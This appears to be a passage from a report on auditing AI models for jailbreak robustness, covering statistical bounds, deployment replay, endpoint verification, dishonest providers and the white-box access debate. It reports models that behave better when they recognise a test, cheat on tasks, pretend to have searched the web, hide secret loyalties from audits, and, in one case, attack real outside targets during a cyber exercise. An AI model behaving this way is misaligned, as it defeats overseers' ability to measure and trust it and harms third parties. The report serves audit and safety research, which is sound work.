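An ordinary confidence interval does not reveal this. By the rule of three, 10,000 queries without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 0.03% on the failure rate for prompts like the auditor's. Both models in the example meet that bound, but model B's failure rate in use is a thousand times higher.

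### How far the bound reaches

An auditor doesn't have to sample at random, and can choose each query in the light of earlier replies. Srivastava has a separate bound for this adaptive auditor:

$$\text{error}\;\ge\;\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon)$$

With the numbers from the example, the adaptive lower bound on the error is 0.000002, about 30,000 times smaller than the bound for random sampling. Srivastava proves this bound by choosing at random which of all possible inputs meet the condition. Every query then has the same small chance $\varepsilon$ of meeting it, so no strategy can do better than chance. But a real user's query has the same small chance on average, so the failure is as rare in use as in testing. The adaptive bound by itself therefore doesn't imply that a skilled auditor could overlook a large risk, as Srivastava notes.

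Srivastava also proves a stronger result, that a failure can be constant in use and still stay hidden from any auditor with realistic computing power. This result depends on an unproven cryptographic assumption and on someone having deliberately built the model to hide the failure.

The main bounds also assume that the safe and unsafe models behave identically whenever the condition is absent. Real weaknesses often cause milder failures on similar inputs, which can lead a tester to the serious ones. Automated searches that learn from a model's replies have broken strong safeguards, which would be unlikely if the weak points were scattered at random. Srivastava acknowledges that the proofs concern worst-case models and don't show that ordinary training produces anything like them.

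The large error of 0.068 therefore applies to an auditor who keeps drawing prompts from one pool and never considers what the pool lacks. Someone who runs a fixed benchmark and reports the score fits this description.

### Which conditions can an auditor guess?

Testing takes far fewer queries once the auditor can specify the condition under which a system might fail. Suppose a system fails in 5% of its replies under a condition that one test query in 10,000 meets. Random sampling needs about 600,000 queries for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, while testing only under that condition needs 59 queries for the same chance.

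Many conditions are easy to guess from the product's intended use, such as the languages it supports, the length of its conversations, the instructions that business customers will give it, and the files and tools it can use. Several failures described earlier occurred under such conditions. For example, attacks on some models succeeded much more often when they ran over several messages. Testing 20 such conditions with 59 queries each takes 1,180 queries, which is affordable. But a failure may need two or three conditions at once. Testing all 190 pairs would take about 11,000 queries, and all 1,140 triples about 67,000, so the auditor soon has to choose among combinations. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, likewise recommend targeted tests for image classifiers because nobody can cover all possible inputs.

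An auditor can also take prompts from real use, which contains conditions that nobody thought of. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI took users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They calculated that, with about 700,000 replies, any new kind of misbehaviour occurring more than about once in 35,000 would almost certainly appear at least ten times. They assumed that ten cases would be enough for their automated audit to notice it. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of a million.

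Outsiders can try a similar test with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Estimates of how often models misbehaved were off by a factor of 2.44 on average when based on WildChat, compared with 1.75 when based on OpenAI's recent private data. Both sources mostly represent ordinary users, so an auditor worried about attackers still needs to test the model with attacks.

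Replaying real conversations doesn't reproduce every condition a model meets after release. Among other behaviours, Williams and colleagues tracked "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. For GPT-5.4, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from replayed conversations, but the rate after release was 35.2, about 20 times the prediction. The prompts were realistic, and nobody had designed the failure to be more common in use than in testing. The researchers attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real product.

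Another condition that holds in almost all real use but almost no audit is that nobody is testing the model. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, then $\varepsilon$ is close to zero and $\delta$ is close to one. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read transcripts and decide which came from tests. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations and a similar share of replayed ones. The model could therefore recognise conventional tests, mostly from obvious clues such as exam-style questions, but this doesn't show that recognising them changed its behaviour.

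The conventional tests covered coding, mathematics, cheating and scheming. A model's ability to recognise tests may be less of a problem in a jailbreak audit, because a real attacker's prompt also looks like a jailbreak. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, mentions that the model sometimes says during jailbreak tests that the user is attempting a jailbreak, which may make it more robust. The report also cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so an auditor can't rule out the problem by searching the replies for such remarks.

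A condition that someone has chosen in secret is much harder to guess. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, audited small models they had trained to favour one politician covertly in narrow circumstances. Five black-box techniques detected nothing when the auditor knew only that hidden loyalties were possible, or when the auditor knew the circumstances but not the politician. When the auditor knew the politician but not the circumstances, the detection rate was between zero and 17%, depending on the technique and the model. An automated auditor that knew both brought out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations. Even then the evidence was unclear, because the smallest model gave similar replies in 70% of conversations without the special training. Knowing the condition may therefore not be enough if the auditor doesn't also know what kind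 of failure to look for.

When a large test finds no failures, the auditor should check that it could have detected one. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) gives two worrying explanations for a result with no failures: the tests may systematically miss the inputs that cause failures, or the check on the outputs may be faulty. A few failures can therefore be reassuring, because they show that the test can detect them. An auditor can get some of the same reassurance by running the test on a model with a known weakness under the condition of interest.

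### Models that behave alike but differ inside

Srivastava's two models exist only in a proof, but Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, produced real pairs that come fairly close by making an altered version of each of three small open-weight models. They sent both versions 60 plain harmful requests, 15 simple jailbreak prompts and 25 harmless questions. Their internal tests included searching for small changes to the activations at one middle layer that would make the model comply, and training the model on harmful examples to see how quickly it stopped refusing. Each table cell gives the original model's result, then the altered model's.

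| Test | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful replies to plain requests (%) | 0.0 / 0.0 | 1.7 / 0.0 | 13.3 / 5.0 |
| Harmful replies to jailbreak prompts (%) | 6.7 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 33.3 | 20.0 / 26.7 |
| Harmful replies after changes to activations (%) | 3 / 54 | 9 / 86 | 48 / 82 |
| Training steps until 80% of replies were harmful | 10 / 5 | 16.7 / 5 | 25 / 5 |

On plain requests, the altered models looked at least as safe as the originals, and they answered harmless questions about equally well. A program that read the activations without changing them could not tell the versions apart. The internal tests, which made targeted changes to the activations, separated every pair. Random changes of the same size produced harmful replies at most 12% of the time, so the altered models were not just fragile in general.

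The behavioural evidence is weaker than the paper's summary suggests, because the test used only 15 jailbreak prompts. The altered Llama model gave harmful replies to five of them and the original to none. Jiang and colleagues treat this as chance, since the p-value is 0.0625 and the difference ran the other way for Gemma. But a test this small would miss many real differences, since even a difference on five prompts, all in the same direction, doesn't meet the usual 5% threshold.

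A stronger test did find a difference in how the two Llama models responded to text. Jiang and colleagues used the gradient-based attack GCG on 25 harmful requests, and it succeeded on 52% with the altered model and 16% with the original. The search needs white-box access, but it produces text that anyone could send. So the similarity seen on a small set of prompts didn't hold for all prompts, and a good black-box search might have found the difference too. The researchers tried this attack on only one of the three pairs, and they don't claim that prompts alone are enough to exploit the weakness.

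For a hosted chatbot, a weakness that appears only when someone changes the activations or retrains the model may never matter, because ordinary users can do neither. It matters much more if the developer publishes the weights.

Jiang and colleagues call their result "an existence proof". It shows that such models are possible, not that ordinary training produces them or that they are common. They also looked for the pattern in four released models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that still had their safety training. Only Qwen 2.5 7B showed any sign of it, complying with 16 of 60 harmful requests after a targeted change to its activations and with 8 after a random change of the same size. A second kind of targeted change had no clear effect on Qwen, and neither kind had a clear effect on the other three models. Four models of this size are too few to estimate how common the problem is, especially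 among the much larger models that companies now release.

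## Does the result still hold for the product that is released?

An audit before release tests one configuration of a model at one point in time. The public may get something different, because developers keep training their models, other businesses build products on them, and settings change after launch. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2020 study of polarisation on Facebook during which the algorithm changed without notice. The table lists the changes that matter most for a jailbreak audit and their likely effect on the attack success rate (ASR).

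| What differs | Likely effect on the ASR | New audit? |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Up or down, sometimes by a large factor | Yes, in full |
| System prompt | Up or down, and a new role or tone often strengthens some attack | Yes for a new role or new permissions. A sample of the prompts is enough for small edits |
| Filters | Down if the developer adds one, up if it removes or loosens one | Yes, including harmless requests |
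| Tools | Usually up, because web pages and files can bring in harmful content | Yes, with attacks that go through the tool |
| Memory | Probably up, because a user can spread a request over several sessions | Yes, if the audit used only fresh conversations |
| Languages | Up or down, depending on how well the model and its filters handle the language | Yes, in each new language |
| Rate limits | None for a single attempt. Up for repeated attempts if the limit is looser | Usually not. The auditor can recalculate for the new number of attempts |

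Even a minor update can make a model much more vulnerable. The persuasion attack, for example, succeeded 18 times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5. Changes to the system prompt are easier to overlook because the business that writes the prompt often isn't the developer that arranged the audit. Rate limits affect the risk without changing the model, because the ASR rises with the number of attempts.

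A product can also become more vulnerable without changing, when someone publishes a new attack. A developer therefore needs a date for the next audit as well as a list of changes that trigger one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* similarly argues for renewing a model's authorisation regularly. It notes that Mythos Preview's most concerning behaviour emerged only after the first review, when staff were using the model under monitoring.

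### The bare model and the guarded product

Some auditors ask for a model without its filters. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it tests models with open internet access and some safety filters off to find out what they can do. The institute tested Claude Mythos 5 this way on a cybersecurity exercise in July 2026. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The test ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic ships with general-release models such as Fable 5.

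AISI said that these conditions don't reflect how customers use Mythos 5. But iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* points out that Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only by invitation and ships it without the safety classifiers built into Fable 5. In that respect, the test was fairly close to what Mythos 5's customers get, though unlike Fable 5's public service.

A test of the guarded product estimates what an ordinary customer could obtain. A test of the bare model estimates what someone could obtain after getting past the filters, or from a version sold without them. For a single attempt, and a filter that screens prompts or replies, the two are related by

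$$\Pr(\text{harmful reply gets through})=\Pr(\text{model complies})\times\Pr(\text{filter misses it}\mid\text{model complies})$$

Suppose one model complies with 40% of the transformed prompts and its filter misses 5% of the resulting responses. Another model complies with 10% and its filter misses 20%. Both products have an ASR of 2%, but if an attacker finds a way around the filter, the ASR rises to 40% for the first product and only 10% for the second. A developer who knew only the 2% figure wouldn't know whether to work on the model or the filter.

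The auditor has to test the released product directly, with its filters on. Multiplying the model's failure rate by the filter's average miss rate can give the wrong answer, because the same rewording may get a request past both, as the past tense did with OpenAI's o1. The auditor can also test the model without filters using only black-box access, if the developer supplies a second version with the filters off.

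### Checking which model an endpoint serves

Programs reach a hosted model through an *endpoint*, an internet address that accepts prompts and returns replies. Some endpoints belong to resellers, who can charge for an expensive model while passing requests to a cheap one. In March 2026, a million input tokens cost $5.00 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.05 with Qwen3.5-9B. A customer who pays for Opus but unknowingly gets Qwen can't rely on an audit of Opus.

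*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) identifies a model by its answers to questions about obscure facts. Most models agree on common facts, and a model gives a different answer each time when asked about extremely obscure ones. The questions come from the *knowledge boundary* between these extremes, where a model keeps giving the same answer but other models often give different ones. The answer can be wrong, because the auditor only checks whether it matches the recorded one. In a test of four models, each repeated its recorded answers 84–93% of the time, while the other models gave those answers 44–79% of the time.

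The method has three steps:

1. The auditor asks the genuine model for little-known facts with numerical answers, asks about each again under different prompts or settings, and keeps those on which the model is consistent.
2. The auditor puts the remaining questions to the genuine model once more and counts how often it departs from its recorded answers. The upper end of a one-sided 99% confidence interval for this rate is $p_0$, the highest error rate that the auditor will attribute to the genuine model.
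3. The auditor sends the same questions to the suspect endpoint. If $k$ of its $n$ valid answers differ from the recorded ones, the auditor calculates

$$\Pr(X\ge k),\qquad X\sim\mathrm{Binomial}(n,p_0)$$

and flags the endpoint if this probability is below 5%.

For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 differed from its own answers on about 3 of 224 questions, which gives a $p_0$ of about 4.4%. The test would flag an endpoint advertised as this model only if it differed on at least 16 of the 224 questions, or 7%.

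Fang and colleagues tried the method on 16 commercial endpoints. It caught all 155 substitutions in which the replacement was cheaper or in the same price tier, and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of genuine models. Those 16 checks can't rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 17%, but a later round of 28 checks also produced no false alarms, which lowers that limit to about 7%. Checking GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive model in the later round, cost $0.67, excluding the cost of preparing the questions.

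The method also works despite ordinary differences in how a product uses a model. It detected all 60 substitutions and flagged none of 30 genuine endpoints across various system prompts, levels of randomness and retrieved documents. An older method that compares the distributions of replies wrongly flagged 29 of the 30 genuine endpoints.

A reseller can make detection harder by replacing the model for only some requests. In simulations of eight such cases, two rounds of questions detected the substitution 95% of the time once the share of replaced requests was large enough. That share ranged from 15% to 55%, depending on the original model and its replacement. A reseller who replaced the model for one request in ten would usually go undetected.

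Fang and colleagues checked 28 real endpoints on six resale platforms, and their test flagged seven, two of which were close to the threshold. Six of the seven were advertised as Claude models. On seven platforms that sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices, the test flagged the cheaper version on five platforms and the more expensive version on one. The researchers treat a flag as a reason to investigate, since the test can't show why the answers differ.

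An auditor could record a model's answers during the audit and put the same questions to the public endpoint after release. But a match wouldn't show that the product is equally hard to jailbreak. The method is designed to give the same result when the system prompt changes, even though such changes can greatly affect vulnerability. Removing a filter or training the model a little more might also leave its memory for facts intact. The auditor should also repeat some of the jailbreak prompts on the released product.

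### Does the auditor get the same answers as the public?

A provider could serve the right model and still treat the auditor differently, for instance by applying a stricter filter to the auditor's account. Every test would then run under a hidden condition that is absent in ordinary use. Godinot and colleagues describe a similar case, which Reuters reported in 2025. Japanese regulators searched Meta's public ad library for scams. Meta repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the ads they turned up, so the regulators saw fewer scams than they otherwise would have.

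Researchers have mainly studied this problem in fairness audits, which might compare how often a bank's model approves loans for men and for women. A dishonest provider can keep a biased model and change a few of the answers it gives the auditor. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) propose in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* that auditors collect their own examples with known correct answers, such as posts that a moderation system should clearly allow. A provider whose answers look fair but are wrong on too many of these examples has probably altered its answers. The auditor must keep the examples secret, because Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a provider who knows what the auditor expects can always choose answers that look both fair and honest, as long as any such answers exist.

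Godinot and colleagues instead hide which answers the auditor will use. The provider answers a large set of candidate queries and sends a cryptographic digest that prevents it from changing the answers later. The auditor then reads a random selection through *private information retrieval*, a technique for looking up entries in a database without its owner learning which ones. The auditor also includes a few check queries whose true answers it already knows, perhaps from using the public product. If the provider has altered $m$ of $n$ answers, and each of $k$ check queries has a probability $q$ of going unrecognised, the chance of catching it is

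$$1-\left(1-q\,\frac{m}{n}\right)^{k}$$

Suppose an audit has 400 queries, split evenly between two groups, and the gap between the groups is one percentage point above the limit. If the provider knows the queries, it can pass by changing two answers, and five check queries with $q=0.8$ would catch it 2% of the time. If the 400 queries are hidden among 2,000, the provider must change 220 answers to be 95% sure of passing, according to the researchers' formula, and the five check queries would catch it 37% of the time.

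Changing 220 answers is enough to pass, but the provider may not need to change that many. If it accepts roughly even odds of failing, it can change ten, which is the same proportion as two in 400 and no easier to detect. Hiding the queries therefore mainly hinders a provider that needs to be nearly certain of passing. In experiments on three datasets, where the provider aimed for an 80% chance of passing, the method often about doubled the chance of detection. On the hate-speech dataset, where the smallest group was 8% of the candidates, detection remained unlikely even with 50 check queries.

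These methods only partly apply to jailbreak audits. Keeping some test material secret still helps, but checking responses against known correct answers doesn't expose a dishonest provider. The correct response to every seed prompt is a refusal, so a provider that refuses everything the auditor sends looks both safe and honest. Sending harmless requests in the same disguises is a better check, since an unusually strict filter will probably refuse many of those too.

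Hiding the audit queries in a larger set also works less well for jailbreak prompts than for loan applications, which look much alike. A provider can recognise many jailbreak prompts and refuse them all, without knowing which ones the auditor will read. The larger set would need many harmless requests that look like jailbreak prompts, which none of these studies tested.

After release, an auditor can check more directly by sending the same prompts through ordinary customer accounts, if the provider's terms allow it. A language model's replies to the same prompt can vary, so a single differing reply is weak evidence and the auditor has to compare success rates. If 5 of 100 prompts succeeded through the auditor's account and 20 of 100 through ordinary accounts, chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time.

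A provider may also report its own test results and ask the auditor to confirm them. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) shows how an auditor can do this with far fewer evaluations than the provider. Detecting an error of size $g$ in the claimed rate takes about $1/g^2$ evaluations by the provider and about $1/g$ by the auditor. In the simplest version, with $g=0.01$, the auditor picks 10,000 prompts and the provider reports a verdict on the reply to each. The auditor checks that the verdicts roughly match the claimed rate, then re-evaluates 300 of the replies at random. A provider who had falsified 1% of the verdicts would go undetected with probability $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%.

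The method can check a rate of harmful replies, but it can reliably expose an error in that rate only if the error is more than twice the average disagreement between the provider's judge and the auditor's. If the judges disagreed on 11% of replies, as FAR.AI's judge and its human labellers did, the error would have to be more than 22 percentage points. Couteau and colleagues also assume that the provider doesn't change the model once the audit begins, so their method doesn't solve the problem of different versions.

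### Models that recognise a test

Even if the provider is honest, the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. UK AISI measured this after the July 2026 incident. Its October 2026 post, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, accompanies a longer report with the measurements, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). AISI put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises and recorded whether they attacked software projects outside the exercise.

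Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of its runs. Its written reasoning mentioned in only 2% of runs that the exercise might be a test of *alignment*, meaning whether a model acts as its developers intend. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified it as an alignment test 45% of the time. Later Anthropic models recognised the test much more often and attacked much less. Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in 0.3% of its runs and Opus 5.5 in none.

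Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether the newer models were better behaved or just better at spotting the test. A model that recognises a simulation without realising that its conduct is under test could behave worse, because it may think that nothing it does is real. In its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra described the results of its actions as fabricated in 89% of runs, and it tried to deliver malicious code in 32%. It might therefore do so less often in a real setting, while the newer Anthropic models might do so more often.

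To find out whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, researchers can tell it that it is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that this made no significant difference by itself, but telling the model what the test was for did. Giving the correct purpose shifted the results in one direction, and giving an incorrect purpose shifted them in the other. All six of the OpenAI researchers' models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, so a test can also make a model look less safe than it is.

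In a small experiment, peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) tested Anthropic's newest public model, Fable 5.2, on a task that tempted it to cheat. Adding one line that said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced its rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result tentative, and this comparison used only one task.

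These experiments all measured how agents carry out tasks, so the effect on refusals of harmful requests could differ. A jailbreak auditor can check this by adding a similar line to a random half of the prompts. If the ASR falls, the model's behaviour depends on whether it detects a test, and its ASR in ordinary use may be higher than the audit found. If the ASR stays the same, the model may have already detected the test without the line.

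## When is access to replies enough, and what does more access add?

An auditor who sees only a model's replies sometimes can't tell which of two explanations is right. A low attack success rate could mean that the safeguards are good or that the model recognised the test. If the rate rises after an update, either the model or its filter may have become weaker. More access could settle some of these cases, but researchers and auditors disagree about whether an audit needs it.

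### The dispute

Casper and colleagues give five reasons why an audit shouldn't rely on replies alone:

- There are far too many possible inputs to test, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter and may miss unusual failures.
- The auditor can't examine parts of the system separately, such as a filter and the model behind it.
- The results depend on which prompts the auditor chose, and a developer who knows the prompts can change the answers to them without fixing the fault.
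- Attempts to explain a decision from the outside are often wrong, and so are a language model's own explanations of its answers.
- The developer learns little about how to fix a failure. Training on the failed examples may leave the cause in place.

They argue that white-box access helps even when the public will only see replies. Attacks that use gradients search more efficiently, and they find strings of apparent gibberish that a person would be very unlikely to try. White-box access might also give evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to show that a chatbot doesn't tailor its answers to a user's politics. With replies alone, the auditor can only give examples in which it didn't. If a program that reads the model's activations couldn't distinguish conservative users from liberal ones, that would be stronger evidence, though not proof, because such a program can miss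 things. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, one failed to distinguish the altered models from the originals, although other internal tests could.

Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms for a living, answered all five points in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on the blog mathbabe. O'Neil's audits use all the historical data a company or regulator can supply, so they measure how a system treated real people and don't depend on guesses about inputs. O'Neil agrees that replies don't show where a fault lies or how to repair it, but argues that an auditor only has to decide whether something is going wrong. An auditor who was also paid for repairs would have a reason to look for problems that are easy to fix. O'Neil doesn't mind flawed reasoning inside a system that consistently passes a good set of tests, and regards nearly all explanations of algorithms as nonsense.

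Cen and Alur take a position between these two. They consider black-box access the minimum for any audit, but say it can't reveal what the developers intended, whether they followed good practice, or some of what an injured person might need to prove in court. They suggest treating an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor starts from a presumption and needs enough evidence to overturn it, and giving the auditor more access when queries can't supply that evidence. They think full access is often unnecessary, because a procedure built around one developer's methods can't be used widely.

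The legal presumption matters when an audit's results are inconclusive. Suppose the law allows an attack success rate of at most 1%, and the auditor sends 299 independent prompts. If the law presumes that the model is unsafe, the developer needs zero successful attacks to show, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below the limit. If the law presumes that the model is safe, the auditor needs at least seven to show, at the same confidence, that the rate is above it. With one to six successful attacks, the side with the burden of proof loses. More queries would usually settle such a case, and access to the model's weights wouldn't help.

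Much of the dispute is about what an audit is for. Casper and colleagues want an audit to explain failures and help developers fix them, while O'Neil wants a verdict. O'Neil's view suits a jailbreak audit fairly well when it comes to repairs, because the developer's engineers have full access to the model and mainly need the auditor to give them the prompts that worked.

The factual disagreement is about whether the auditor's inputs resemble real ones. O'Neil's answer doesn't apply to an unreleased chatbot, which has no users yet and so lacks the history of decisions that a bank's loan model has. Attackers will also write prompts that aren't in any record. OpenAI's replay of old conversations is the closest equivalent to such a history, but for one kind of misbehaviour it predicted a rate about a twentieth of the real one.

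O'Neil's distinction between finding a fault and locating it also fails when a product relies on a filter. In the earlier example, two products had a 2% attack success rate, but one could be far more dangerous than the other if someone got around its filter. Whether the model would then be safe is the kind of yes-or-no question O'Neil thinks an audit should answer, but the auditor has to test the parts separately to answer it.

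### Searching for planted flaws through queries

An auditing method is hard to judge on a real system because nobody knows how many faults the system has. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, avoided this problem by planting the faults. They trained eight models on stroke patients' records to predict death or disability, then made three flawed copies of each. One copy underestimated the risk for a group of patients, one reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and one had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment.

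OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then audited each of the 32 models three times. It could send invented patients to a model and see the predicted risk, but it had no access to the weights. It was told which three kinds of problem to report, but not that any had been planted.

GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits (96%). The three audits of each model always agreed, so the effective sample size is 24 models, and the 95% confidence interval is 80% to 99%. The one flaw it missed was the weakest of the reversals. A simple script found all 24 flaws, but Liu and Yang knew what to look for when they wrote it and gave it a list of the risk factors.

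False alarms were a much bigger problem. GPT-6 Astra reported at least one problem in 21 of the 24 audits of clean models. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed the test that Liu and Yang had fixed in advance, when they had expected at most 10% to fail. Most of the failed reports described something that was present in the model but too small to pass, such as a slight step in the predicted risk. About 15% of all checkable reports described something that Liu and Yang couldn't find in the model.

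When GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw, it nearly always listed it first. But it also produced lists for the clean models, and the first item on those lists passed the check only 6 times out of 21, so an item ranked first may still be a false alarm. A program can rule out false alarms by checking each report with more queries, which takes time but no further access.

The comparison with white-box access was much smaller. GPT-6 Astra wrote a simplified version of every model without seeing the weights, but it repeated this with the weights for only two neural networks, neither of which had a planted flaw. The simplified versions of these two networks accounted for 95.1% of the variation in their predictions with the weights and 94.7% without them. This measures how well GPT-6 Astra could describe a model, not how well it could find flaws. *Computation, not weight access* (2026), an earlier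 paper by the same researchers, similarly found that AI auditors with a calculation tool did as well without the weights as with them, in tests on simulated networks of up to 38,401 weights.

These results support O'Neil's view for models of this kind, but a chatbot is much harder to audit. The stroke models took 25 numerical inputs and returned an exact number for each patient, while a chatbot accepts any text. An exact number gives an auditor more information than a chatbot's reply does and is closer to seeing token probabilities. The planted flaws were also common. The underestimated groups, for example, made up 6% to 13% of patients, so even random queries would have reached them quickly. The study doesn't test whether an auditor could find a failure that occurs once in 100,000 prompts.

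### What an internal test found and missed

*Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (Fetterman, 2026) tried to find a model's weak points by examining its internals before testing it with any rewritten inputs. The model was Foundation-Sec, a version of Llama 3.1 8B with further training in cybersecurity, and its task was to recognise malicious scripts in PowerShell, Microsoft's scripting language. An attacker can often rewrite such a script to look different but do the same thing, just as a jailbreak rewords a request.

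The internal test removes a suspicious command's name from the model's processing by replacing the name's internal representation with an average one. The auditor then checks how the model's confidence that the script is malicious changes. Confidence should fall, because the command is a warning sign. For one command that downloads web content, it fell by 1.60 log-odds in the original Llama model but rose by 1.13 in Foundation-Sec. The further training had apparently changed how the model used the command's name. When Fetterman replaced the name with its standard abbreviation in four malicious scripts, Foundation-Sec labelled all four harmless.

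But the internal test missed most of the weaknesses. Foundation-Sec misjudged 19 of 153 rewritten scripts, while Llama misjudged none. Four of the 19 involved the command that the test had flagged, and 13 involved a second command or its abbreviation, which the test hadn't flagged. The 153 ordinary queries revealed both problems, but an auditor who relied on the internal test would have found only the smaller one.

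The model's weaknesses also changed with its instructions. After Fetterman told Foundation-Sec to judge each script by its overall purpose, the model caught the abbreviated download command. But on 43 scripts with unusual capital letters, its mistakes rose from 5 to 12. Fetterman recommends the internal test for deciding which commands to test first, which is about all the evidence supports. The groups of scripts were small, often only four. The method also needs the weights of both the original model and the retrained one.

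An auditor with access to training can run other kinds of test. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, deliberately mislabelled 1% of an image classifier's training pictures, choosing ones the classifier was likely to find difficult. After training, they checked whether tiny changes to the pixels could restore the correct label. This worked for 91.10% of the pictures whose wrong label the classifier had learned. A standard attack with changes of the same size succeeded on only 36.82% of ordinary pictures.

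The two percentages measure different things. The classifier had learned the wrong labels despite the evidence from all its other training pictures, so it isn't surprising that a small change could undo them. The result shows that a classifier can be far weaker at some points than it is on average, which an overall success rate hides. The result also applies to the training method more than to a particular model, because the auditor has to train a new copy on data that includes the mislabelled pictures.

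### The costs of deeper access

Developers worry that closer access will leak a model's weights or the methods used to build it. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their own programs on a model through an interface that never hands over the weights. The interface has to restrict what it returns, because someone could reconstruct the weights from some combinations of internal values. Auditors could instead develop their tests on a mock model, or work in a secure room at the developer's offices, as nuclear inspectors already do on site. Casper and colleagues add that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since rival companies regularly try to hire them.

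Outside organisations can still be targets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

Confidentiality can also prevent readers from checking the results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. A jailbreak is easier to verify, because anyone with the prompt and access to the product can try it.

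Deeper audits also take more time and skill. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working for eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. The small fraud audit described earlier needs 600 messages and someone to check the replies.

Finally, more access makes the auditor more dependent on the developer, who decides what to show and can end the arrangement. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But few organisations have the necessary skills, and developers want those skills too. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire, one of its outside assessors, for more than $5 billion.

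### Options between replies and weights

Token probabilities are useful for measuring rare events, which would otherwise take a huge number of attempts to observe. The auditor can write out a harmful reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ and calculate its chance directly:

$$\Pr(y\mid x)=\prod_{t}\Pr(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

An auditor can calculate the probability of a specific harmful reply in one pass through the model, provided that the interface gives probabilities for text the auditor supplies. The result covers only that exact wording. The model could comply in many other ways, so the true chance of a harmful reply may be much higher.

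Access to a version of the product without its filters is probably the most useful addition to a jailbreak audit, because it shows how much of the protection comes from the model itself. The developer normally has such a version already. The main risk is misuse, so the developer has to control who can reach it.

Auditors can learn things from a developer's documents that they can't learn by prompting the model. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic supplied five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In a later review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but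 thought the models might already have crossed one of the company's early warning thresholds. Outsiders who see a developer's evidence can therefore reach a different conclusion from the developer. Documents can't replace testing, though, because they describe what the developer did and found, and the model may have faults that the developer hasn't noticed.

### Who gets what access in late 2026

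Outside testers used to see a model mainly when it was nearly ready for release. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that outside assessors of o3 had received early versions as well as the final candidates for release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version is too late for some risks, because companies use new models internally long before they release them. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees. Its argument is strong for harm inside the company but weaker for a jailbreak audit, which tests what the public could get from the finished product.

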